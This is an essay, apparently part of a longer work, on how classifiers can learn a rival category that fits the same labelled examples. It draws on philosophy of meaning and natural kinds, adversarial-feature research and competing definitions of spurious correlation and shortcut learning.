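# When a Classifier Learns a Different Category That Fits the Same Examples

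## What labelled examples fix and what they leave open

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers learn their categories from examples that people have labelled, but the examples don't always determine which category the program learns. Suppose a plant nursery wants software that finds sick plants in photographs. Its staff collect ten thousand pictures and label each one "sick" or "healthy". The nursery keeps its plants in grey pots but moves a plant into a red pot as soon as someone notices that it is ill, so every sick plant in the pictures is in a red pot and every healthy one is in a grey pot. A program that responds only to the colour of the pot will label all ten thousand pictures correctly. But it will be useless to the nursery, which most wants to find the sick plants that nobody has noticed yet, because those are still in grey pots.

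Sickness is the *intended property* here, the one the designers meant the labels to mark. The *learned property* is the one the program's output follows when it and the intended property differ. An input that has one of these properties but not the other, such as a sick plant in a grey pot or a healthy plant in a red one, is a *conflict case*. The nursery's collection contains no conflict cases. The rival property can be less trivial than the colour of a pot. "Already noticed by the staff" fits the same pictures, and some rivals are natural kinds, groupings whose members share many properties for a common reason.

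### Training and testing

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets out the parts of the process using the example of learning to pick tasty papayas. The set X contains all the things one may wish to label, each described by a list of features, such as a papaya's colour and softness or the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. The set Y contains the labels, usually just 0 and 1. The training data is a finite sequence of labelled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ).

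Training produces a prediction rule h, which assigns a label to every input in X, including inputs that nobody has labelled. In a neural network, the rule depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start the network with random weights, run the training pictures through it and compare its outputs with the labels. A *loss* expresses the mismatch as a single number, which in the simplest version is the number of errors. The training procedure then changes the weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

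A low training loss is weak evidence by itself, since a network could reach it by memorising the pictures. The remedy is to split the data, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes as the simple trick on which machine learning depends. The nursery's engineers might set aside two thousand pictures at random, train the program on the other eight thousand, and then score it on the two thousand it was not trained on. They want to know the program's true error, which Ben David (2024) defines in lecture slides as the probability that its label h(x) differs from the correct label f(x) when the source generates a new x. The held-out score estimates that probability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)*, borrowing a phrase from Hardt, calls such scores the field's "iron rule", because a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier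 score.

The estimate from a held-out test applies only to data from the same source as the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The nursery's two thousand test pictures come from the same greenhouse and show the same pots as the other eight thousand.

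### Extension and intension

Philosophers had terms for this situation well before anyone trained an image classifier. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, defines the *extension* of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. In his example, the creatures with hearts may be exactly the creatures with kidneys. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then have the same extension but different meanings. Properties that belong to exactly the same things are *coextensive*.

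The part of meaning that differs is the *intension*. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), Carnap defines the intension of a word for a speaker as, roughly, the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. His *Meaning and Necessity* had earlier drawn the same distinction, between the class a predicate applies to and the property it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" is an extensionally adequate definition of "George Washington", but not an intensionally adequate one, since somebody else could have held the office first.

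Coextension is relative to a set of cases. If Quine's guess about hearts and kidneys is right, no scan or dissection of any actual animal would separate the two terms. The coincidence at the nursery is much more fragile because it holds only within one collection of photographs. A single healthy plant in a red pot from a nearby garden centre would break the coincidence.

Carnap asks what an investigator can conclude from an extension alone. He imagines two linguists who study the German of a man named Karl and agree about every object to which Karl applies the word *Pferd*. One translates it as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations fit everything Karl has called or will ever call a *Pferd*. Even a sample that included everything in the world would not settle the choice, because many properties, possibly infinitely many, share any given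 extension. Quine had concluded that the lexicographer has nothing to be right or wrong about in such a choice. Carnap answers that the linguists should ask about possible cases as well as actual ones. They can show Karl a picture of a horse with a horn on its forehead and ask whether that is a *Pferd*. This is a conflict case, so Karl's reply counts for one translation and against the other.

Karl may not have an answer, however. Carnap observes that people have almost no trouble sorting the animals now alive into humans and others, but would hesitate over a creature halfway between a man and a dog, because they have never had a reason to decide. He calls this intensional vagueness. Designers are in the same position. The nursery's staff may never have decided whether a plant that carries a virus without symptoms is sick. Until they do, a picture of one in a grey pot cannot show whether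 the program has learned the property they intended, because they have not settled whether that property covers such a plant.

### Defining by words and defining by pointing

One can teach a category by stating the condition for membership in words, as a dictionary does, or by pointing at examples, as adults do with small children. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, notes that if someone points at one tiger and says "tiger", a listener may think the word means "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing". He called pointing at examples an extensional definition. Readers of the essay objected that an extensional definition, strictly speaking, covers every member of the category, and that pointing at a few samples is *ostensive* definition. The correction matters here because a training set only ever contains a sample of a category's members.

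In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a teacher who points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The learner might think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Wittgenstein concludes that "an ostensive definition can be variously interpreted in every case", and that the learner's later use of the word shows how he interpreted it. The teacher can prevent some misunderstandings by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but only if the learner already knows the word "number".

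*On Ostensive Definitions (1959)* gives the general form of a definition by pointing. For every x, x is an N if and only if x is, in respect R and to degree D, like samples A, B, … and unlike samples K, L, …. Pointing supplies the samples but not R or D, which the learner has to fill in. Even with the nursery's ten thousand pictures as samples, R could still be the state of the leaves or the colour of the pot. The manager would tell a new employee to ignore the pots and look at the leaves, but an ordinary image classifier receives only pixels and a 0 or a 1, without even the word "sick" that the engineers use for the label.

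### Why the score cannot separate the two rules

The point has a short proof. Let f be the rule that answers 1 for a sick plant and 0 for a healthy one, and let g be the rule that answers 1 for a red pot and 0 for any other. The training loss of a rule h over m examples is

L(h) = (1/m) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ)],

where ℓ is 0 if the rule's answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. Suppose that f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every training input. Then ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) for every i. The two sums are equal term by term, and L(f) = L(g). The same reasoning applies to any test set without conflict cases, so f and g get the same test score too.

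The proof holds however large m is, and whether or not the labels are correct. If an employee mislabelled fifty pictures, each rule would make the same fifty errors.

A few conflict cases from a source give only limited help in telling the two rules apart. If a new picture from the source has probability p of being a conflict case, the rules' true error rates can differ by at most p, because they give the same answer on every other picture. Suppose one nursery picture in a thousand shows a sick plant in a grey pot or a healthy one in a red pot, and f is always right. The pot rule is then right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a random test set of a thousand pictures has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no conflict cases (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

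The property that training produces could also be something other than sickness or pot colour. Two simple combinations of them fit the collection equally well:

| Picture | Sick | In a red pot | Sick and in a red pot | Sick or in a red pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick plant, red pot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Healthy plant, grey pot | no | no | no | no |
| Sick plant, grey pot | yes | no | no | yes |
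| Healthy plant, red pot | no | yes | no | yes |

The collection contains only pictures of the kinds in the top two rows, where all four rules agree. If an engineer tests the program on healthy plants in red pots and it calls them healthy, that rules out "in a red pot" and "sick or in a red pot". The program might still have learned "sick *and* in a red pot", in which case it will miss every sick plant in a grey pot.

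Far more rules than these fit the training set. If there are N possible inputs and the training set covers m of them, then 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ yes-or-no rules agree with f on all the training inputs. Even for ten-by-ten images with black-or-white pixels, N is about 10³⁰. Nearly all these rules are arbitrary lists that match no category anyone would name, and no ordinary network could represent most of them.

The proof assumes that f and g give identical outputs on the training inputs. Real networks usually output a degree of confidence, and the loss is usually lower when the network is more confident in the right label, so two rules that agree on every yes and no can still differ a little in loss. Engineers often also add a penalty on large weights, which can favour one rule over another that fits equally well. Training may therefore have a strong tendency towards pots or leaves. But when two rules give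 identical outputs on the training set, something other than the labels must cause that tendency.

Machine learning researchers call this general condition *underspecification*. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally strong held-out scores, and they compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. *Predicting is not Understanding (2022)* defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training domain. D'Amour and colleagues found it in production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. When they varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, the resulting models had about the same held-out scores but behaved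 differently on other kinds of tests.

### A classifier's "intension" in computing

Some writers on AI use "intension" in another sense. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Intension vs. extension* defines an intensional concept as the code or statistical pattern used to decide whether something belongs, and the extension as everything that passes. For example, the extension of the test "does 2 evenly divide x?" is the even numbers. For a network that sorts cat photographs from other photographs, the intension is the network itself, with its weights and propagation rules. The extension is the set of pictures it classifies as cats, which omits some cat photographs and includes some pictures with no cat in them.

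The computing sense of "intension" descends from Carnap's. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, credited Carnap with the plan to treat intensions as functions that determine extensions, and a trained classifier is such a function. But two networks with different weights might give the same answer to every possible picture. They would then have different intensions in the computing sense, where the intension is the code, but the same intension in Carnap's sense, because an object must meet the same condition to get a yes from either.

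Neither sense gives the condition the designers had in mind. If a network's extension is defined as whatever it accepts, the network cannot be wrong about its own extension. By that definition, the nursery's program classifies every plant correctly, because "sick" means whatever the program calls sick. Its answers can be mistaken only when someone compares them with an outside condition, that the plant is ill, and the weights encode that condition only if training happened to put it there.

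### What remains to find out

Three questions remain. When the labels are consistent with more than one property, which one will the trained model track? What makes it true that the model tracks that property and not another? And how could anyone find out which one it tracks?

Quine's doubt about the dictionary also applies to what makes a description of the classifier true. One could hold that "it detects sickness" and "it detects red pots" describe the program equally well when it has only processed the nursery's pictures. Carnap would reply that the program already has dispositions to respond to pictures it has not processed, and that the two descriptions imply different responses.

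Carnap applies two methods of investigation to an imaginary robot that answers yes or no when presented with an object and a word. The investigator can present objects and record the answers, or he can study the robot's blueprint and calculate how it would respond, even to a unicorn, which he could never put in front of it. Carnap thought the blueprint method was more powerful because it can give a general answer, while testing covers one case at a time.

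Testing has a close modern counterpart, which D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluation. Engineers change one thing in an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. The nursery's engineers, for example, could edit a photograph so that the pot turns from red to grey and the leaves stay the same. The blueprint method is harder to apply to a trained network. Carnap's robot came with a plan. The engineers who train a network can read every weight, but nobody chose those weights, and no plan explains what each one is for.

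## Natural kinds, and when the wrong category is one of them

Most red things have nothing in common except their colour. Plants that nursery staff have recognised as ill have more in common, because the staff have probably sprayed them, cut off their worst leaves and moved them away from the others. Someone who knows that a plant is in this group can predict several other things about it.

A grouping is a candidate for a natural kind if it supports predictions in this way because of how the world is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". Gold's atomic structure accounts for its colour and malleability, so a chemist who identifies a lump as gold can also predict that it will dissolve in mercury. The shoes are grouped together only because of a shopper's budget. The word "natural" describes the grouping, not its members, so an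 element that exists only in laboratories can still be a natural kind.

A model that has learned the wrong property may still have learned a natural kind. Whether it has depends on what makes a grouping a natural kind, which philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that examples alone do not explain why some groupings support prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the two categories are coextensive among these emeralds, which fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". An emerald first observed in 2051 is a conflict case because the two statements imply different colours for it.

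The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not, but this difference depends on which words a person learned first. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts Goodman's argument. Suppose that "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman called predicates like "green" *projectible*, meaning that observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. But he needed an independent account of which predicates are projectible, and he concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practice, a preference that could be a historical accident.

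Entrenchment doesn't help much in judging what a new classifier has learned, because the classifier has no history of successful predictions with either predicate. Theories of natural kinds look for the difference between green and grue in the things themselves, or at least in something less accidental than habit.

### Shared properties and similarity

Magnus (2015), in *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds*, sets out the theory with which most histories of natural kinds begin. Mill observed that white things share only their whiteness and whatever follows from it, whereas samples of phosphorus share indefinitely many properties beyond the few that chemists use to identify it. A chemist who heats one sample can therefore infer how others will behave when heated. Mill called such classes Kinds and required that their shared properties not be derivable from one another.

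M. H. Towry objected to Mill in 1887 that nature contains neither the class of white things nor the class of horses, because people made both. Towry thought intermediate cases suggested that the two classes differ at most in degree. Magnus defends Mill with the example of the class of things that are either phosphorus or sandwiches. If nothing in the world distinguished phosphorus from that class, an experiment on phosphorus would support conclusions about sandwiches as well as it supports conclusions about phosphorus.

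In 1888, Fabian Franklin and Christine Ladd Franklin accepted that the difference was real, but they thought there must be a reason why the shared properties of a Kind occur together. In their view, either general causal laws connect the properties, as probably happens with sodium, or the members have a common origin, as the members of a species do. They also saw no limit to the number of ways a common origin might show itself. Their proposal includes groupings that Mill's would exclude, and it fits a set of scans from one hospital rather well.

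Quine returned to the question in 1969 with Goodman's puzzle in mind. Two green emeralds are more similar to each other than a green one is to a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue, and Quine held that this similarity justifies the inference to further green emeralds. He thought that people are born with a sense of similarity, which natural selection has roughly fitted to the regularities that mattered to their ancestors. Science later corrects this sense. Zoologists, for example, can replace judgements about how alike two animals look with facts about how recently they shared an ancestor.

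Quine's notion of a kind is very broad. He counted positively charged objects as a kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that this would group a uranium nucleus with a balloon rubbed on a jumper. His appeal to evolution gives people some reason to trust their own sense of similarity, but no reason to expect that a neural network, which did not evolve, will group pictures in the same way.

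### Hidden structure

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that membership in a natural kind depends on a hidden structure, which science may discover long after people have named the kind. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", but Putnam argued that it isn't water, because it lacks the structure of the liquid that people on Earth call "water".

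Twin Earth creates a harder problem than the pots did. A sick plant in a grey pot looks different from a sick plant in a red one, but a photograph of a glass of H₂O could match one of a glass of XYZ pixel for pixel. A classifier computes its answer h(x) from the photograph x alone, so it must give both glasses the same label, and no amount of training can make it right about both. The same would be true of two identical chest scans, one from a cured patient and the other from someone who was never ill.

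Jade is a real case of the same sort. People long applied the name to two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so two green stones can look alike and belong to different kinds. If every stone labelled "jade" in a training set happens to be jadeite, the label fits both "jade" and "jadeite", and a piece of nephrite is a conflict case. Some names of illnesses also group different kinds together. Pneumonia, for example, covers lung infections caused by bacteria, viruses or fungi, and a drug that works against one of these may do nothing against another.

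The theory has trouble even with water. A single molecule of H₂O is not wet or drinkable, and a glass of water also contains other particles, such as H₃O⁺, whose constant interactions help to produce water's familiar properties. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, describes experiments by the psychologist Barbara Malt in which people's use of the word "water" did not match how much H₂O they thought a liquid contained. They did not call tea water, although they believed it is almost entirely H₂O, but they did apply the word to sewer water, which they thought contained much less.

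Nathan Salmon objected that the argument from Twin Earth assumes the theory it is meant to support. To get from "this sample is H₂O" to "all water must be H₂O", the argument needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and that premise already contains the theory. Biological species are a further difficulty, since evolution can change almost any trait, and biologists have not found traits that all and only the members of a species share.

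### Clusters and their mechanisms

Richard Boyd's theory fits species better. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, and a member can lack any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a worm that lives at hot vents on the ocean floor, has no gut, and depends on bacteria inside its body for food. A worm born without something the bacteria need will soon die, so the traits of the species stay together from one generation to the next. Some philosophers use a similar idea to explain what a thought is about.

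The mechanism is the theory's weak point. Carl Craver argued that people's interests partly determine where one mechanism stops and another starts, and when two mechanisms count as the same. That would bring convention back into a theory that was supposed to describe the world. Matthew Slater proposed dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster be stable enough to support predictions.

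Boyd's theory allows groupings that people have created to be kinds. A society's conventions decide who counts as married, but Khalidi notes that married and unmarried men in many societies differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Things that are round and green, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, have nothing else in common. For Khalidi, the useful distinction is therefore between kinds and arbitrary groupings, and a conventional category can be either.

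### The sceptics

Conventionalists doubt that science's categories have any special standing. The milder ones think that natural divisions may exist but that scientists probably haven't found them. The stronger ones deny that there are any, so a botanist's way of sorting plants is no more natural than a cook's. John Dupré, by contrast, holds that the world contains many real groupings, which cut across one another, and that different inquiries rightly use different ones. One biologist may sort organisms by ancestry, while another groups worms, fungi and some bacteria together because they all feed on decaying matter.

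Anjan Chakravartty suspects that theories this permissive amount to conventionalism. Khalidi raises a problem for sceptics, who usually admit that some categories are more useful than others. If the useful ones do not correspond to anything real, sceptics need another explanation of why they work.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) brings the dispute close to machine learning. Hennig, a statistician who studies methods for finding groups in unlabelled data, thinks researchers are wrong to expect to find the true groups from the data alone. There are usually many ways to divide a dataset into real categories. An archive of chest scans, for example, might divide as cleanly by hospital as by illness. Researchers therefore have to say which kind of grouping they are looking for, and why.

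### Four things a model might learn

Suppose the designers want a program that detects tuberculosis in chest scans. It might learn to detect the illness, or it might learn to detect whether the patient has been treated for it, or whether the scan comes from hospital A, where most of the tuberculosis patients in the training set went. (Medical researchers have found models that relied on chest drains and on signs of the hospital.) Or it might learn an arbitrary pixel pattern, a combination of bright and dark points that nothing in the patient, the scanner or the clinic produces more often in one group than in another. None of the philosophers above wrote about these cases, but it is fairly clear what their theories imply about them.

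| Theory | Tuberculosis | Treatment for it | Hospital A | Arbitrary pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's Kinds | doubtful | no | no | no |
| The Franklins' amendment | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quine's similarity | yes, by medical standards | yes, by medical standards | weakly | no |
| Kripke and Putnam's hidden structure | yes | no | no | no |
| Boyd's clusters | yes | yes | yes, while its routines last | no |
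| Dupré's many real groupings | yes | yes | yes, for some inquiries | no, unless some inquiry needs it |
| Strong conventionalism | no | no | no | no |

Mill might not count tuberculosis as a natural kind, because the cough, the fever and the shadow on the scan all follow from one infection, and he wanted a kind's properties not to follow from one another. Kripke and Putnam would accept it because a single species of bacterium causes the symptoms, much as water's chemical structure explains its look and taste. They would reject the category of treated patients, because two patients' bodies could be identical inside even if only one patient had ever taken the drugs.

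Treatment is a good candidate for a natural kind on Boyd's theory. Doctors follow a standard course of treatment, so patients who have had it also tend to have a confirmed diagnosis, months of antibiotics, repeated clinic visits and a better chance of recovery. Hospital A is a weaker candidate. Its scans come from the same machine and the same local population, and its staff position patients in similar ways, but many of these similarities would disappear if the hospital bought a new scanner.

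The theories disagree most about treatment and the hospital, the two wrong categories that could arguably count as natural kinds. Whether they do matters less to a designer than the fact that each carries other information with it, which even most sceptics would accept.

### What the errors look like

If the learned property is a natural kind, it should support predictions of its own, so the model's errors should follow a pattern that can be mistaken for competence. If the property is arbitrary, nothing else about the patients should help predict the errors. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference.

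Suppose 1,000 people have scans and 100 of them have tuberculosis. Doctors are already treating 80 of the 100. Of the 900 people without the illness, 18 had treatment in the past and recovered. A model that tracks treatment will classify 962 of the scans correctly. It finds the 80 patients in treatment, misses the other 20 who have tuberculosis, and wrongly flags the 18 who have recovered.

A model might instead track an arbitrary pattern that matched the labels in a small training set by luck and appears in one new scan in ten, regardless of who the patient is. The model will find about 10 of the 100 ill people and raise about 90 false alarms, so it will classify about 820 scans correctly. A program that called everyone healthy would classify 900 correctly. The model will miss treated and untreated patients at the same rate.

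The treatment model's error would be hard to detect. A reviewer who checked the files of the people it flagged would find a diagnosis, prescriptions and follow-up appointments in every one. The model would probably also score well at a second hospital with the same standards of care. It misses only the 20 ill people whom no doctor is treating yet, and they are the patients a doctor would most want it to find.

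The nursery example shows that this argument needs a correction. Redness is not a kind for Mill or for Boyd, but the program that looks for red pots also makes orderly errors, since it misses exactly the sick plants that the staff have not noticed. The learned property need not be a kind to produce that order, because one dependable link between red pots and the staff noticing a plant is enough. A kind has many such links, so more of a reviewer's checks will agree with the model, and they will keep agreeing in more places. Another nursery may have no red pots, for example, but its staff will still spray the plants they have noticed.

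When a model learns an arbitrary pattern, its errors have no order only in the sense that nothing in the records, including age, treatment and hospital, predicts them. A trained network is normally a fixed rule, so it gives the same wrong answer each time it processes the same scan, and every patient it misses lacks the pattern. Such a pattern also does badly as soon as engineers test the model on new scans from the same source. If a pattern keeps predicting the labels on new images, something must connect the pattern with the labels, however arbitrary it looks to a person.

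### Image features that mean nothing to people

Researchers found patterns like this while studying *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered so that a network misclassifies them. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. As Buckner recounts, an alteration that fooled one network often fooled others too, and with the same wrong label. Researchers had at first suspected that each network had fitted accidental noise in its own training set, but that would not explain why different networks made the same mistake.

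Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that ordinary photographs contain *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label well, though people cannot make sense of them and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. An adversarial change to a picture of a dog would then work by adding the non-robust features of, say, cats.

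They tested the idea by training a network on ordinary photographs and then altering each photograph slightly until the network assigned it to a different class. If the network now classified a picture of a dog as a cat, they relabelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their proper labels. The new network classified many of them correctly, even though the labels it was trained on would have looked wrong to a person.

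The researchers made two versions of the relabelled set. In one, they chose each new class at random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule; for example, every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible dog and the hidden cat pattern then both predicted the label "cat", much as sickness and red pots did at the nursery. Ordinary photographs served as conflict cases, in which a network that had learned only the visible shapes would have called dogs cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the result as evidence that networks can learn the hidden features even when the visible ones point to another class.

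Ilyas and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. When they removed the non-robust features from a training set, networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Other groups repeated and extended the experiments. One critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the wrong labels came from a network that had itself trained on correct ones, so information about the correct labels could have leaked into the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the information could have leaked only through the non-robust features.

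The experiments make it hard to dismiss these features as noise. Buckner warned that they still might not be real properties of cats and dogs, because they could be *artefacts*, patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but the flare was not in the scene. Buckner's second example comes from his own life. On sunny days, flickering light through the trees of a certain German forest regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of vision. During his time in Germany, the aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

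But a feature isn't an artefact just because people cannot perceive it. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that most people lack, and they can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans. Buckner suggests that networks that predict protein folding might likewise use real patterns too complicated for people to grasp. In Quine's history of kinds, science started from the similarities that evolution made obvious to people. If Buckner is right, networks might give science another starting point.

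Buckner proposes two ways to tell the cases apart. Researchers can train many different types of network on the same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be a by-product of one design. They can also change the feature and see what else changes. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably real, whereas medicine that stopped the aura would leave the forest as it was. He acknowledges that the second test may be too strict for some sciences.

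Being treated for tuberculosis would easily pass the intervention test, because giving or withholding the drugs changes much else about the patient. It would still be the wrong property for a program meant to detect the disease. Buckner's tests can show that a feature is real, but not that it is the one the designers meant.

Later work has not settled what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that they are generally useful, and notes that Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labels. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people lack. He also reports a proposal by the philosopher Florian Boge that networks learn only stand-ins, which function like concepts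 in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their connections to other concepts.

By January 2026, part of the disagreement was about individual images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some altered images exploit non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues thought, while others, which it calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An adversarial bug gives no reason to think that the network has found a hidden category in the data.

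## How this differs from spurious correlation

Many machine learning researchers would call the link between red pots and sick plants a *spurious correlation*, and would say that a program relying on the pots had taken a *shortcut*. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that separate research communities study this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of the names, Clever Hans, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. The terms also have competing definitions, some of which leave out the case in which two properties coincide exactly.

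### Definitions of spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third factor affects both variables, rather than because one causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, but changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is stable and useful even though it is spurious in the statistical sense.

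Machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way, partly because their models learn from fixed collections of data, in which nobody can change one thing to see what happens to another. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found four other standards. Depending on the researcher, a correlation is spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, if it fails to hold in new data, if a person would not use it, or if using it causes harm. Each standard requires a choice. For example, no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so a researcher who asks for one that generalises has to say where it should hold.

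*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines spurious correlation in terms of relevance. The relevant features are the input features that a model should use for its task, and a correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper's running example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between bird and background exists outside the dataset. If every photograph of a waterbird also carried the photographer's signature, that link would come only from how the pictures were collected. Both correlations are spurious if the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to classify the habitat, the background would be relevant instead of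 the bird's features.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute more narrowly, as one that does not predict the label and occurs with more than one class. The red pots at the nursery are not spurious by this definition, because they occur only with sick plants and predict the label perfectly. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one, and that its strength should not decide whether it is spurious. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also uses the wider definition, with the term "perfect spurious correlation" for cases where some combinations of label and attribute are missing from the training data.

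*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, November 2026) gives a definition that also excludes the pots, but for a different reason. It divides a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks, and it must carry no such information once the model is in use. If the core part shows whether a plant is sick, the label is already certain, and the pot adds no information. The pot would count as spurious only if the visible signs of sickness were sometimes too faint to determine the label.

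### Definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and does well on a test set from the same source, but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. The intended rule succeeds on all three. Some other rules fit the training data but fail even on the test set from the same source.

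Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Geirhos and colleagues note that nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended property. They therefore treat properties that match exactly in the training data as an ordinary case of shortcut learning, although Ye and colleagues' definition of spurious correlation would exclude it.

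Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing two features, α and β, on pairs of inputs. One set of pairs, Ω_α, contains all the pairs that differ in α and match in β. The other, Ω_β, contains the pairs that match in α and differ in β. For each set k, they calculate

S_k(f) = average over Ω_k of [same answer] − [same class],

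where each bracket is 1 if it is true of the pair and 0 if it is not. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β for the model f if S_α(f) is less than S_β(f). Half the difference, (S_β − S_α)/2, measures the bias towards the shortcut.

Let α be the colour of the pot and β be sickness, and suppose the nursery's program classifies plants by pot colour. A sick plant in a red pot and a sick plant in a grey one form a pair in Ω_α. They belong to the same class but get different answers, so S_α is −1. A sick plant and a healthy plant, both in grey pots, form a pair in Ω_β. They belong to different classes but get the same answer, so S_β is 1. The bias is 1, the largest possible value. A program that classified plants by sickness would score 0 on both sets and have no bias.

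Every pair in Ω_α contains a conflict case. The pairs come from the whole space of inputs, so the definition can apply to the nursery's program even though the training set has no such pairs. But if no possible input had one feature without the other, both sets would be empty and the two averages would be undefined.

### Four grades of overlap

The evidence that could separate two properties depends on how closely they overlap and in which cases. If the overlap is *partial*, some training examples have one property but not the other. The labels on those examples help separate the two, and engineers can check how a model handles them. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such examples to screen text classifiers for shortcuts. Suppose the word "delicious" usually appears in favourable restaurant reviews. The method collects the training reviews that contain "delicious" but have an unfavourable label. If the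 model calls these reviews favourable more often than it does a control group without the word, the model probably relies on the word.

The overlap can instead be *exact in the training data* while conflict cases exist elsewhere. The labels then can't distinguish the two categories, so someone has to find or make a conflict case. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, whose colour and smell had matched throughout the experiment. Their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared when the researchers controlled for smell.

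Tanaka and colleagues made conflict cases for models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the candidate solutions' scores, so stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't change the correct prediction. When the researchers stretched the scores in the test problems, one model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. The model had been using the sizes of the scores, which the algorithms ignore.

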